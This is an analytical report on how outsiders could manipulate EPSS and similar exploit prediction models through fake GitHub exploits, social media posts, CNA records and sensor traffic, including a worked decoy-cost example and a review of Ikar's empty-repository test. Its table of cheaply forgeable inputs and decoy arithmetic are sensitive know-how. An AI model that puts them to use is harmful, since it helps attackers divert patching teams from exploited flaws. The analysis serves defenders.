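# Data poisoning and signal spoofing against machine-learned vulnerability prioritisation

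## How exploit prediction models turn public signals into a patching order

Vulnerability prioritisation means deciding which known software flaws to fix first. Security teams have to choose because researchers publish flaws faster than organisations can install the fixes, and because attackers exploit only a small share of them. Many teams now sort the backlog with an exploit prediction model, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. One of the most widely used, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), publishes a free daily probability for every catalogued flaw. These models use a good deal of material that outsiders can create, such as exploit code on GitHub, the stars that users give it, and posts on social media. Outsiders can therefore produce a false score by faking the evidence about a flaw (signal spoofing) or by corrupting the examples from which a model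 learns (data poisoning).

### More flaws than anyone can fix

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE, gives one vulnerability an identifier and a short record with a description, the affected product and some references. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), often the vendors of the affected products, assign the identifiers and publish the records. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a running count by an AI research group, shows 47,801 CVEs for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December. November 2026 had 17,223, about four times January's total. In Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, attributes most of the surge to AI-driven bug hunting.

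Patching has not sped up to match. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the third version of EPSS, cites a study of hundreds of companies in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities a month and a quarter fixed less than 6.6%. Verizon's more recent annual report on data breaches found that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by Tenable, a security vendor that contributed data. Empirical Security's *The DBIR Confirms the New Bottleneck in Security* (2026) adds, from the same report, that organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week, even for flaws that attackers are known to use.

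Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains and runs EPSS, says about 1 in 40 published vulnerabilities (2.5%) are "ever exploited in the wild", but the "ever" is doubtful because two other counts are higher. Jacobs and colleagues found attempts against 12,243 of 192,035 CVEs (6.4%) over six and a half years. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* mentions telemetry on more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, nearly 6% of the roughly 318,000 that EPSS now scores. One in 40 better fits the share attacked within a single 30-day window, the period that EPSS forecasts.

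Other counts are lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives VulnCheck's rate for the first half of 2026 as about 1.3%, and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives Google's figure for flaws disclosed in 2026 as 0.23%, or one in 431. The gap is partly due to definitions, because EPSS counts any attempt that a sensor records, successful or not, against CVEs of any age, while Google's percentage covers only this year's flaws, which attackers have had less time to target. By any of these counts, a team that patched at random would spend more than nine-tenths of its effort on flaws that nobody was attacking.

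### Severity scores, exploit code and lists of known attacks

The traditional way to prioritise vulnerabilities is by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 on properties such as how complex an attack is and what privileges it requires. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. In Epoch AI's count, 46% of the CVEs published in November 2026 fell into one of those two bands, so sorting by severity still put nearly 8,000 new flaws at the top of the list that month. A CVSS score also usually stays the same after publication, regardless of what attackers do. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* explains that CVSS rates how bad an attack would be, while EPSS rates how likely one is to come soon.

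The odds can change when someone publishes a proof of concept (PoC), code that shows a vulnerability can be exploited. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, which uses the vendor's own data, found a public PoC for 2.6% of the 63,862 CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025, and 56% of those PoCs appeared in under a week. A PoC is not an attack, and some do not work reliably. Exploits packaged as modules in Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers, are among the more dependable.

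A known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) list records flaws that attackers are known to have targeted, and the best-known one is run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to Parla's *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (2024), a flaw qualifies when someone has seen a successful or attempted attack on it and clear guidance for fixing it exists. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) counted only 283 flaws added so far that year, about three for every thousand reported. The list is also late by design, because a flaw qualifies only after an attack or attempt. An exploit prediction model is meant to take account of attackers, which severity scores ignore, without waiting for an attack.

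### One CVE on its way through EPSS

Elastic's *First EPSS*, the documentation for a tool that imports EPSS scores into Elastic's security software, shows that CVE-2024-8348 had a probability of 0.00045 and a percentile of 0.16323 on 31 August 2024. EPSS was then on version 3, the version that Jacobs and colleagues document in most detail.

The process begins by collecting 1,477 values for the CVE. Each is a signal, an observation about the flaw that the model uses as input.

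| Input group in EPSS version 3 | Number of inputs | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose product the flaw affects |
| Weakness type | 188 | The category of programming error |
| Description | 147 | Phrases such as "remote attacker" or "code execution" |
| References | 17 | Links in the CVE record, in total and by type |
| CVSS metrics | 15 | The components of the severity score |
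| Scanners and attack tools | 4 | Whether each of four tools can test for the flaw |
| Published exploit code | 3 | Presence on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Presence on CISA's KEV list or on lists from Google Project Zero and Trend Micro |
| Social media | 3 | Twitter posts over 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

The number of inputs in a group is a poor predictor of the group's influence on the score. Jacobs and colleagues measured influence with SHAP values, which split each score into a contribution from every input. The group for published exploit code had only three of the 1,477 inputs but contributed more on average than any other group. The most influential single input was the number of references in the CVE record.

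The model learns how to weigh these signals by training on past outcomes, called labels. The labels come from intrusion-detection systems and honeypots (machines set up to attract attackers) run by partners such as Fortinet and GreyNoise. A CVE's label for a given day is 1 if any partner's sensors matched traffic to a known attack on that CVE, and 0 otherwise.

EPSS then converts the 1,477 values into a score with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. One path might run: no Metasploit module, no mention of remote attackers in the description, more than a year old. At the end of every path is a number that moves the score up or down. One tree on its own gives a crude answer, so the training algorithm builds many in sequence. It fits the first tree to the labels, works out how far off the predictions still are, fits a second tree to those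 remaining errors, and carries on in the same way. Version 3 uses 65 rounds. Its trees can be up to 20 tests deep, and the algorithm shrinks each tree's correction to 0.11 of its full size so that no single tree dominates. In the standard form of the method, the score for a CVE is

total = b + 0.11 × (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₆₅)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

where b is a starting value and each t is the number at the end of the path that the CVE takes through one tree. A total of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a total of about −7.7 to the 0.00045 of CVE-2024-8348. Because a path can test several inputs in a row, the effect of one signal depends on the others. A PoC may add a lot to the score of a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet and hardly anything to one that needs physical access.

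A single yes-or-no signal can still change a score substantially. Parla describes this happening to Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, under version 2 of EPSS. The score fell by more than 30 percentage points when the flaw's Metasploit module disappeared from public view, and recovered when the module returned about 25 days later. The flaw itself had not changed, and people had kept publishing new variants of the exploit on GitHub throughout. Nobody was trying to deceive the model, and later versions may respond differently.

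The output also has to work as a probability, not only as a ranking. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the CVEs it scores at around 10% are attacked in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues compared predicted with observed rates and found a close match. They also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. That is good, but low Brier scores are easier to get when attacks are rare. Just under 8,000 of some 192,000 CVEs saw activity in the test month, so forecasting 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.04.

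Calibration allows a team to combine scores. If a server has several flaws with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…. A hundred flaws like CVE-2024-8348 would give a combined probability of about 4.4%. The forecast covers activity that the partners' sensors detect anywhere, not an attack on that particular server.

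The second number in the entry, the percentile, is a rank. The US coordination centre CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes it as comparing one CVE's score with all the others. CVE-2024-8348 scored higher than about 16% of CVEs. Most probabilities are close to zero, so a rise of a few percentage points can move a flaw far up the queue of a team that sorts by percentile. On the paper's test date in December 2022, only 7.3% of CVEs scored 0.088 or more, so a flaw with a probability of about 9% already ranked near the 93rd percentile. GitHub (2024) illustrates the two numbers with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile. In the paper's test data, that score would have ranked higher, since only 3.5% of CVEs reached even 0.36.

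### Five versions, and how well they work

Version 1 was a 16-variable formula that predicted exploitation in the first year after a flaw was published, and it was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Its creators formed a working group at FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, in 2020 and began publishing daily scores in January 2021. Version 2, released in March 2022, replaced the formula with boosted trees that used 1,164 inputs, and it adopted the 30-day window. The change meant users could no longer score flaws that had no public CVE. Version 3 followed in March 2023 with more sources of exploitation data.

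Version 4 came about two years later. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* lists malware activity and detections on individual computers among the new evidence of exploitation. New inputs included mentions on hundreds of websites and feeds, and reports from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. The developers dropped a handful of sources that were no longer updated, grouped the weakness types into 22 categories and stopped scoring CVEs marked as rejected in the CVE list.

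EPSS version 5 went live on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* attributes its improvement to better optimisation, refined calibration and a better classifier for published exploit code. Some scores jumped that day, probably because of the new model. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* page shows that flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71%, and its *CVE-2026-5613* page shows another rising from 0.09% to 0.69%. Anyone who looks for manipulation in score histories has to allow for such jumps.

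The EPSS developers judge a patching rule by three measures. Coverage is the share of exploited CVEs that the rule selects, efficiency is the share of selected CVEs that attackers exploited, and effort is the share of all CVEs that the rule selects. Jacobs and colleagues applied several rules to data as of 1 December 2022 and checked them against the next 30 days. For CVSS and EPSS, they used the cut-off that best balanced coverage and efficiency.

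| Patch a CVE if it has… | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 9.7 or above | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| a place on CISA's KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| a Metasploit module | about 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| EPSS version 1 score of 0.20 or above | 2.9% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| EPSS version 2 score of 0.16 or above | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 0.36 or above | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

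Empirical Security made a similar comparison for version 4, its own product. The common rule "patch everything with CVSS 7 and above" flagged 50.7% of CVEs and covered 74.6% of the exploited ones, with an efficiency of about 6%. At roughly the same coverage, EPSS flagged only 6% of CVEs and raised efficiency to 47%. The severity rule did little better than chance, since a random half of all CVEs would on average cover half of the exploited ones.

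The company reports that version 5 scores 0.633 on the same data where version 4 scored 0.514, an improvement of 23%. It does not name the metric, but it says a perfect model would score 1.0 and a random guess about 0.025. This suggests average precision, though that still needs confirming. Average precision is calculated by going down the list from the highest score, recording the efficiency so far at each exploited CVE, and averaging the results. A random order scores about the same as the share of CVEs that attackers exploit, which matches the company's figure of 1 in 40. The version 3 paper reported 0.7795 on a closely related metric, the area under the curve that plots efficiency against coverage. The drop from 0.7795 to version 4's 0.514 does not show that the model got worse, because the two tests used different dates and different evidence of exploitation.

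All these results come from people who build EPSS, and they are measured against exploitation detected by the partners' sensors, so an attack that no sensor could recognise does not count as a miss. Parla, an independent researcher, tested EPSS against CISA's KEV list instead and found weaker performance. Of 250 CVEs added to the list between March 2023 and July 2024, more than two-thirds had an EPSS score below 0.36 just before they were listed. The test is harsh because it covers only exploited flaws, some of them exploited before or soon after publication, when there is little data for a forecast. KEV membership is also one of the model's inputs, so a jump in score after listing is to be expected. Still, Parla's results support the view that EPSS scores for new flaws often lag behind public reports, which makes the quality of early public signals more important.

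### Where the scores end up

Few teams need to fetch EPSS scores themselves. Empirical Security says more than 100 vendors use its models, including Microsoft Defender, AWS Inspector, Google's Mandiant and Wiz, CrowdStrike, Qualys and Rapid7. GitHub also shows the scores in its public advisory database. The vendor count is self-reported, but if it is roughly right, a distorted EPSS score would reach many patch queues within a day.

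Some vendors run their own models alongside EPSS. Unlike EPSS, Tenable's Vulnerability Priority Rating (VPR) is a score out of 10 that gives equal weight to the likelihood of exploitation and the CVSS estimate of the damage. Its inputs also differ and, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Priority Rating Risk Scoring Enhancements* (2026), include CVSS, the US National Vulnerability Database, exploit databases, threat-intelligence partners, the company's own researchers, CISA, GitHub and the social network Mastodon. Generative AI also reads selected web articles and tags CVEs with labels such as exploited in the wild or targeted by ransomware. The model uses these tags in its prediction, so a news story can affect the score without a person having checked it. Tenable says that VPR marks 1.6% of CVEs as urgent, whereas CVSS rates 60% as high or critical. Both figures measure workload, and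 the smaller one is an improvement only if it still covers the flaws that are exploited.

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that someone might manipulate the data EPSS takes from sources such as GitHub and Twitter. They knew of no such attack, expected the variety of sources to limit how much of the model's input an attacker could change, and left the matter for later work. Manipulation could affect a model either during training or once it is in use. F5 Labs, a security research group that supplies sensor data to EPSS, distinguishes runtime inputs, which a finished model converts into today's score, from training inputs, which determine how much weight each signal carries.

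Signal spoofing manipulates a model's runtime inputs without changing the model. For example, an attacker can raise a harmless CVE's next score by uploading a fake exploit for it. Data poisoning changes the model itself through its training inputs. If an attacker sends sham attacks to the sensors for months, the next version learns to give high scores to a kind of flaw that real attackers ignore.

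## Who could want a false score, and which inputs outsiders can write

Intruders, software vendors and people who publish exploits could all gain from pushing a CVE's score up (inflation) or down (suppression), but the evidence that they try is uneven. People fake popularity on GitHub on a large scale, but the idea that intruders plant false signals to mislead patching teams is still conjecture.

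### Who would gain

An intruder with a working exploit for a public flaw would like victims to leave that flaw unpatched. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) simulated an intruder who posts on Twitter so that a prediction model gives victims no early warning. A real intruder could more easily keep the exploit private, so that no public signal appears, or attack flaws that already have low scores, as Jacobs and colleagues suggest. They knew of no evidence that attackers do this, but most EPSS probabilities are close to zero, so attackers would have many flaws to choose from.

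Intruders might also inflate the score of a flaw they have no interest in, as a decoy to draw patching effort away from other flaws. Ikar (2024), in *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, warns that false signals could divert resources from real threats. Ikar works for Morphisec, which sells a rival prioritisation product, and cites no case of an intruder doing this. A decoy works only if the target runs the affected software. In an account of its Global Model, a commercial sibling of EPSS, Empirical Security suggests that teams set the probability to zero for any flaw they are certain they do not have. The intruder would therefore need to know what the target runs, or pick decoys in software that almost everyone runs.

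A vendor may prefer a low score for a flaw in its own product, and a vendor that is also a CNA writes the CVE record itself. The public evidence shows disagreement about such records, but analysts can disagree honestly. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), compares CNAs' severity ratings with its own. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) gives GitHub, a CNA, a match rate of 82.5%. For example, GitHub rated the attack complexity of one flaw as high, which lowers severity, and NIST rated it as low.

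Parla describes a more suggestive case involving Fortinet, which supplies exploitation data to EPSS and also sells security appliances. Two flaws in its products were on CISA's KEV list, yet neither had reached an EPSS score of 36%, and one had stayed near zero for six months. Parla suggests that the data has a blind spot. Nothing in the case shows that Fortinet withheld data, and EPSS gave low scores to many other vendors' flaws before CISA listed them.

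The best-documented motive is attention. A researcher gains reputation from a popular exploit repository, and anyone selling a fake exploit needs buyers to find it. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, measured how often people inflate stars, the platform's most widely used sign of popularity. Their subtitle mentions popularity contests, spam and malware, but not vulnerability scores. The study covers GitHub as a whole, and version 3 of EPSS did not count stars, so it is relevant here mainly as evidence that a market for false popularity already exists.

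Misleading data can make a model wrong without anyone having tried to fool it, so a suspicious score is weak evidence of an attack. Version 3 of EPSS counted original Twitter posts about a CVE and did not try to filter out bots, so an account that automatically announced every new CVE added to the counts. Jacobs and colleagues also could not separate malicious traffic at the sensors from probes by researchers and security companies. They believed the harmless share was small but had no reliable way to estimate it.

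### What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change

Suciu and colleagues developed the FAIL model to describe attackers who have only partial knowledge and control. It treats each item that a model scores as a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For EPSS, the item is a CVE and the features are its signals. The name comes from four dimensions:

- **Features:** the subset of features that the attacker can read.
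- **Algorithm:** the learning method that the attacker uses to build a practice copy of the model, which may differ from the real one.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples that the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** the subset of features that the attacker can modify.

An attacker can learn much but not all about the features EPSS uses. The version 3 paper gives the input groups and their sources, and most of the values are public. The paper does not list every feature, as Parla points out, and the announcements of versions 4 and 5 only outline what changed. The Global Model now uses 2,823 features, including summaries of past exploitation that come partly from commercial sources.

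The algorithm is mostly public too, including the main settings of version 3. An attacker may not need a copy of the model to practise on, because the daily scores are public and anyone could add a signal, wait for the next score and try again. Empirical Security offers paying customers hourly updates, which would shorten the wait.

The training instances are harder to obtain. The CVEs are public, but many of the labels come from partners' private sensor networks. An attacker could do without the labels by training a copy of the model to reproduce past EPSS scores, since FIRST keeps an archive of the daily files.

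EPSS therefore constrains an outsider most on leverage. Suciu and colleagues measured how much such a limit can matter by attacking a network that recognises handwritten digits. Like signal spoofing, their attack changes the inputs to a finished model. An attacker with full knowledge and control of the image succeeded 80% of the time, and limiting the changes to 62% of the image left that rate the same. Tighter limits did reduce it, to 34% when the attacker could change 41% of the image and to 4% when the attacker could change 18%.

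Hiding features also helped. Success fell to 3% when the attacker prepared the attack without seeing 32% of the image. Neither result applies directly to EPSS. A published exploit can affect a CVE's score more than any single pixel affects how a digit is classified, and an attacker who can check the real score every day has less need to know all the features.

### The inputs, and who can write them

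The table below applies the idea of leverage to each group of inputs. The costs are rough judgements, not measured prices. The last row covers labels and the past sightings that the Global Model also uses as signals.

| Input group | Who can write it | Cost of a fake | Who checks it | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code on GitHub | Anyone with an account | Minutes | A classifier that feeds EPSS | Yes, the owner can delete it, though copies may survive |
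| Exploit-DB and Metasploit | Anyone can submit, but maintainers decide | Code good enough to pass review | The maintainers | Yes, they can withdraw an entry |
| Scanners and attack tools | Contributors and maintainers | A test good enough to pass review | The maintainers | Yes, in a later release |
| Social media posts | Anyone with an account | Minutes for a few, more for a network of accounts | Nobody, in version 3 of EPSS | Yes, and old posts drop out of the counts |
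| Web articles and feeds | Publishers that the model follows | Low for a publisher, higher for someone who must persuade one | Editors, where there are any | Partly, since other sites may have repeated the story |
| CVE description and references | The CNA | Low for the CNA, higher for an outsider | Mainly the CNA itself | Yes, the CNA can amend the record |
| CVSS, weakness type and affected vendor | The CNA, NVD and other authorised publishers | Low for the CNA, higher for an outsider | NVD, for some records | Yes, by amending the record |
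| CISA's KEV list and similar lists | The organisation that runs the list | Evidence that convinces its staff | Its staff | Yes, they can remove an entry |
| Sightings of exploitation | Anyone whose traffic reaches a partner's sensors | Traffic that resembles a known attack | The partners and the model's developers | Only if the developers correct the history |

In version 3, any outsider could change only four of the 1,477 inputs (0.3%) without prior review: the GitHub flag and the three counts of Twitter posts. The GitHub flag, however, belongs to the most influential group of inputs. Most new exploit code also appears on GitHub, where it gets less review before publication than on Exploit-DB or in Metasploit. Jacobs and colleagues counted 1,591 exploits published on GitHub in 2022, against 196 on Exploit-DB and 94 in Metasploit. Empirical Security says version 5 has a better classifier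 for GitHub exploit code but does not publish the classifier's error rate.

Posts are nearly as easy to fake. In the version 3 data, a median of 1,308 original posts per day mentioned any CVE. A few dozen posts about an obscure flaw would therefore greatly increase that flaw's count while barely changing the daily total. Buying retweets would have had no effect, because the counts excluded them.

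In version 3 of EPSS, CNAs directly controlled a vulnerability's description and list of references, and the number of references was the most influential single input. The severity, weakness type and vendor data came from NVD. Since version 4, EPSS has used data from CNAs and other authorised publishers as a backup when NVD has not supplied severity or product details.

For new flaws, that backup is probably now the usual source of severity data. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the data available 30 days after each CVE was published. They preferred NVD's own scores but could use one for only 19.6% of the eligible CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025. Other providers supplied 62.8%, and the remaining 17.6% had no usable score. NVD's share rose to 32.3% for the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026, however, NIST said it would no longer routinely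 add its own score when a CNA had supplied one.

The check on CNAs also covers few records. GitHub's match rate comes from 320 comparisons, of which 264 agreed. At eight severity metrics per CVE, those comparisons cover 40 CVEs, apparently out of 12,394 that GitHub had scored. A sample of that size can reveal that a CNA habitually underrates flaws, but it would probably miss a single falsified record.

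EPSS draws on a variety of sources, but these are often not independent, which weakens the protection against manipulation that Jacobs and colleagues expected from the variety. A fake exploit on GitHub may prompt bots to post about it and websites to report it, so one act changes several inputs. Suciu and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem, in which an attacker who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes the number of tweets. They suggest drawing features from uncorrelated sources, which is a stricter requirement than using many sources.

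### Why raising a score is easier than lowering it

Most of the signals that outsiders can write are signs of danger. A published exploit or a burst of posts indicates interest in a flaw. The model already treats the absence of such signals as a lack of interest, so outsiders have no equivalent post to publish that would indicate it. To suppress a score directly, an outsider would have to remove other people's repositories, posts and articles. The attacker whom Suciu and colleagues simulated could not do that or edit the vulnerability databases.

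It is also easier to add a false exploitation label than to suppress a true one. One partner's report is enough to mark a CVE as exploited, so deceiving a single sensor network can create a false sighting. To hide a real attack, an attacker would have to keep it from every partner that could recognise it, which is difficult when attacking on a large scale. A careful intruder with a few chosen victims may manage it through stealth, without faking any data.

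In a model built from decision trees, adding a signal can lower the score when certain other signals are present, unless the developers impose a rule against it. An attacker could look for such a combination by trial and error, but there might not be one for the vulnerability they care about, and any they find could stop working when the developers train the next version.

Suppressing a score is more practical for people who control an existing signal. The maintainers of a toolkit can withdraw a module, and a CNA can reword a CVE's description or reject the CVE, after which EPSS no longer scores it. Log4Shell's score fell by a large amount when its Metasploit module disappeared, and its score under version 2 dropped by 10 points when it lost a tag that marked it as remote. Parla reports no sign that anyone made either change to influence the score.

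An outsider without that control has two indirect ways to lower a flaw's rank. The first is data poisoning, which trains the model to treat certain signals as harmless. Suciu and colleagues tried this with an attack called StingRay, which seldom worked against an exploit predictor because the attacker could change only the Twitter features. The second is to raise the scores of decoys so that they rank above the flaw, whose own score stays the same.

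### What thirty decoys would cost a patching team

Suppose a team has 1,900 open CVEs and each month patches the 100 with the highest scores. The scores are accurate until someone interferes with them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Position in the queue | Number of CVEs | Average chance of attack in 30 days | Expected number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 70 | 70 | 40% | 28 |
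| 71 to 100 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| 101 to 1,900 | 1,800 | 0.5% | 9 |

The team expects attacks on 40 of its CVEs, 31 of which are in the top 100. Its coverage is 31/40, or 77.5%, and its efficiency is 31%.

An attacker now picks 30 ordinary CVEs from the bottom group and inflates their scores until they enter the top 70. The CVEs that held positions 71 to 100 move down to 101 to 130, and the team leaves them for another month. The cost is

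expected loss = (sum of the true probabilities of the displaced CVEs) − (sum of the true probabilities of the decoys)

or 30 × 0.10 − 30 × 0.005 = 2.85 attacked CVEs left unpatched. Coverage falls to 28.15/40, or about 70%. If the displaced CVEs had each had a 1% chance of attack, the same 30 decoys would have cost the team only 0.15. The number of decoys therefore says little about the damage, which depends mostly on how dangerous the displaced CVEs were.

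This average can also be too low, because an intruder who has already decided to use one of the displaced flaws knows that its chance of attack is 100%, whatever the model estimates. To push a CVE from position r out of a list of N, the intruder needs N − r + 1 decoys above it. In a list of 100, a flaw in position 85 takes 16 decoys to displace, and one in position 10 takes 91. Rank suppression is most practical against flaws that only just made the list.

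The effect is also temporary. Once the team patches the decoys, they leave the queue, and the displaced flaws move to the top of the next month's list. An attacker who wanted a longer delay would need new decoys every month. EPSS forecasts exploitation activity anywhere, so 2.85 attacked CVEs does not mean 2.85 break-ins at this company.

A team that patches every CVE above a fixed threshold would lose time instead. The decoys would lengthen its list from 100 CVEs to 130, and it would still patch all the dangerous ones if it had time to finish the list. Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS Thresholds*, a practitioners' guide, recommends starting with a threshold of around 10% and adjusting it to the team's capacity. If the team raised its threshold to bring the list back to 100, the decoys would again displace other CVEs.

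### Cut-offs and ties

In all these cases the decoys matter only because they cross the cut-off. If a flaw in the example moves from position 1,500 to position 400, its score changes a lot, but the team still patches the same 100 CVEs. The fake signals in Ikar's test moved a real CVE from the 41st to the 51st percentile, which would have changed nothing for a team that patches the top 10%. A CVE in position 101, however, needs to rise only one place to enter the list. A measurement of manipulation therefore has to include the starting score and the users' cut-off as well as the change in score.

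Ties complicate this, because a score cannot rank CVEs that share it. Martinuz and Ceravolo compared CVSS and EPSS lists that each selected 5% of new CVEs, which meant 1,919 places for the 2025 group. On the CVSS list, 241 CVEs scored above 9.8, and 3,743 tied at 9.8 for the remaining 1,678 places. Those places went to the CVEs published earliest, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. CISA later added 40 of the eligible CVEs to its KEV list. The CVSS list contained five of them, but could have contained between three and nine with a different choice among the tied CVEs.

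On such a list, a CNA that assigned 9.9 would put its flaw ahead of the entire tied block, and any score below 9.8 would exclude it. CVE-2025-68613 shows the effect of a changed score, though nothing suggests manipulation. A week after publication, it was on the list with a score of 9.9 from a provider other than NVD. By day 30 NVD had supplied its own score of 8.8, which took the flaw off the CVSS list while its EPSS score rose from 0.035 to 0.638. CISA added it to the KEV list in March 2026.

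EPSS scores are much finer-grained. In the same study, the groups tied at the cut-off contained between one and 19 CVEs, so tie-breaking affects few CVEs and an attacker has to overtake competing CVEs on score. This becomes easier if a team sorts by CVSS first and uses EPSS to break ties. With 3,743 tied CVEs competing for 1,678 places, the cut-off would fall near the middle of the tied group, where even a modest fake increase in EPSS could win a place.

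## Fake exploit code

Published exploit code is influential in EPSS and easy to fake. In 2024 Ikar tried to raise a real EPSS score with an empty file and some machine-written posts. The score rose, but by far less than one would expect from the published numbers, and possibly for an unrelated reason. Fake exploit code is common on GitHub. Most people who publish it seem to want attention, money or malware victims, and any effect on a prediction model is incidental.

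### Why exploit code predicts attacks

A working PoC saves an attacker the work of finding the faulty code and the input that triggers it, which building an exploit from a CVE description requires. In *Exploring the landscape of CVE-related Proof-of-Concepts published on GitHub*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Robin The (2026) notes that released exploit code often develops into a complete tool that attackers use on live systems.

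PoCs also reflect which flaws people consider worth attacking. Robin The found that PoCs disproportionately concern severe, remotely exploitable flaws. Criminals would probably target many of those flaws even without published code, so part of the correlation between PoCs and attacks comes from a shared cause.

The sensors that supply EPSS's labels may add to the correlation. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes how detection engineers at companies such as GreyNoise find a PoC, run it against a vulnerable machine, study the traffic and write a detection rule. Because EPSS counts only attacks that sensors recognise, a PoC may increase the number of recorded attacks just by making attacks easier to detect.

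An empty repository saves attackers no work, reflects nobody's judgement of the flaw and produces no traffic from which to write a detection rule. But if a model receives only a yes-or-no flag for published code, an empty repository that sets the flag changes the score as much as a working exploit would.

### How a CVE number in a name becomes an exploit

To link code to a CVE, a tool has to find the CVE's number somewhere. In *How security professionals are being attacked*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2022) used GitHub's search, which checks repository names and descriptions, to look for each CVE number from 2017 to 2021 in several spellings. After automated and some manual checks, they discarded 172 results that were not PoCs and kept 47,313 repositories.

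Those checks probably missed some. GitHub had identified no programming language in 31,858 of the repositories, about two-thirds, and according to the paper, some of these contained only a text file explaining the attack. A search by number relies on the owner's word that the repository contains an exploit and that the exploit works against the flaw in the title, and faking either claim takes no skill. The search can also return honest uploads that aren't exploits, such as study notes or a script that only tests whether a machine is vulnerable.

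Genuine matches are a valuable signal because they are rare. The search found repositories for 2,775 CVEs, or 3.2% of those issued in the five years. Only a CVE's first repository could change the GitHub flag in version 3 of EPSS, so anyone who wanted to inflate a score this way would choose a flaw with no PoC.

### Ikar's test on CVE-2017-1235

CVE-2017-1235 affects version 8.0 of IBM WebSphere MQ, software that passes messages between applications. A logged-in user could crash part of it by ending a client program at the wrong moment. IBM's security bulletin, *IBM MQ termination of a client application causes denial of service* (Harran), rates the severity 3.1 out of 10, while NVD rates it 6.5.

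Ikar wanted a flaw with few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub, so that any effect of adding them would be easier to detect. Ikar used ChatGPT to write tweets about the flaw and created a GitHub repository called CVE-2017-1235_exploit, containing only an empty Python file. The article does not give the number of tweets.

According to Ikar, the score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14 and the percentile from the 41st to the 51st. Ikar acknowledged that something else could have caused the change but thought this unlikely, because the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier.

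### A rise of 0.04 percentage points

EPSS scores run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.1 should mean a 10% chance of exploitation. However, a flaw with a 10% chance could not have been at the 41st percentile. On any given day, a higher score cannot have a lower percentile, and 2024 scores for other CVEs show roughly how scores and percentiles corresponded. In July, Vulners' *CVE-2017-1298* page gave a score of 0.003, or 0.3%, at the 67.8th percentile, so a score of 10% would have ranked higher. In April, CVE Details' page *Vulnerability Details : CVE-2017-1557* listed a similar IBM flaw at 0.09% and about the 36th percentile.

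The table adds Elastic's example from the first section and reads Ikar's two scores as percentages.

| CVE | When in 2024 | Score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-8348 | August | 0.045% | 16th |
| CVE-2017-1557 | April | 0.09% | 36th |
| CVE-2017-1235, before the test | Not stated | 0.10% | 41st |
| CVE-2017-1235, after the test | Not stated | 0.14% | 51st |
| CVE-2017-1298 | July | 0.3% | 68th |

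The numbers fit the other scores well when read this way. The estimated chance of exploitation almost certainly rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, an increase of 0.04 percentage points. The mistake is easy to make because websites display EPSS scores in different formats. GitHub uses percentages, while Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2017-1235* uses a fraction of 1.

The same fake could still matter more for another flaw. In the EPSS formula, a move from 0.10% to 0.14% corresponds to an increase of about 0.34 in the total from the decision trees:

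ln(0.0014 / 0.9986) − ln(0.0010 / 0.9990) ≈ 0.34

Adding 0.34 to the total of a flaw that started at 8% would raise its score to about 10.9%, above a 10% threshold. CVE-2017-1235 would have needed about 13 more increases of that size to cross that threshold.

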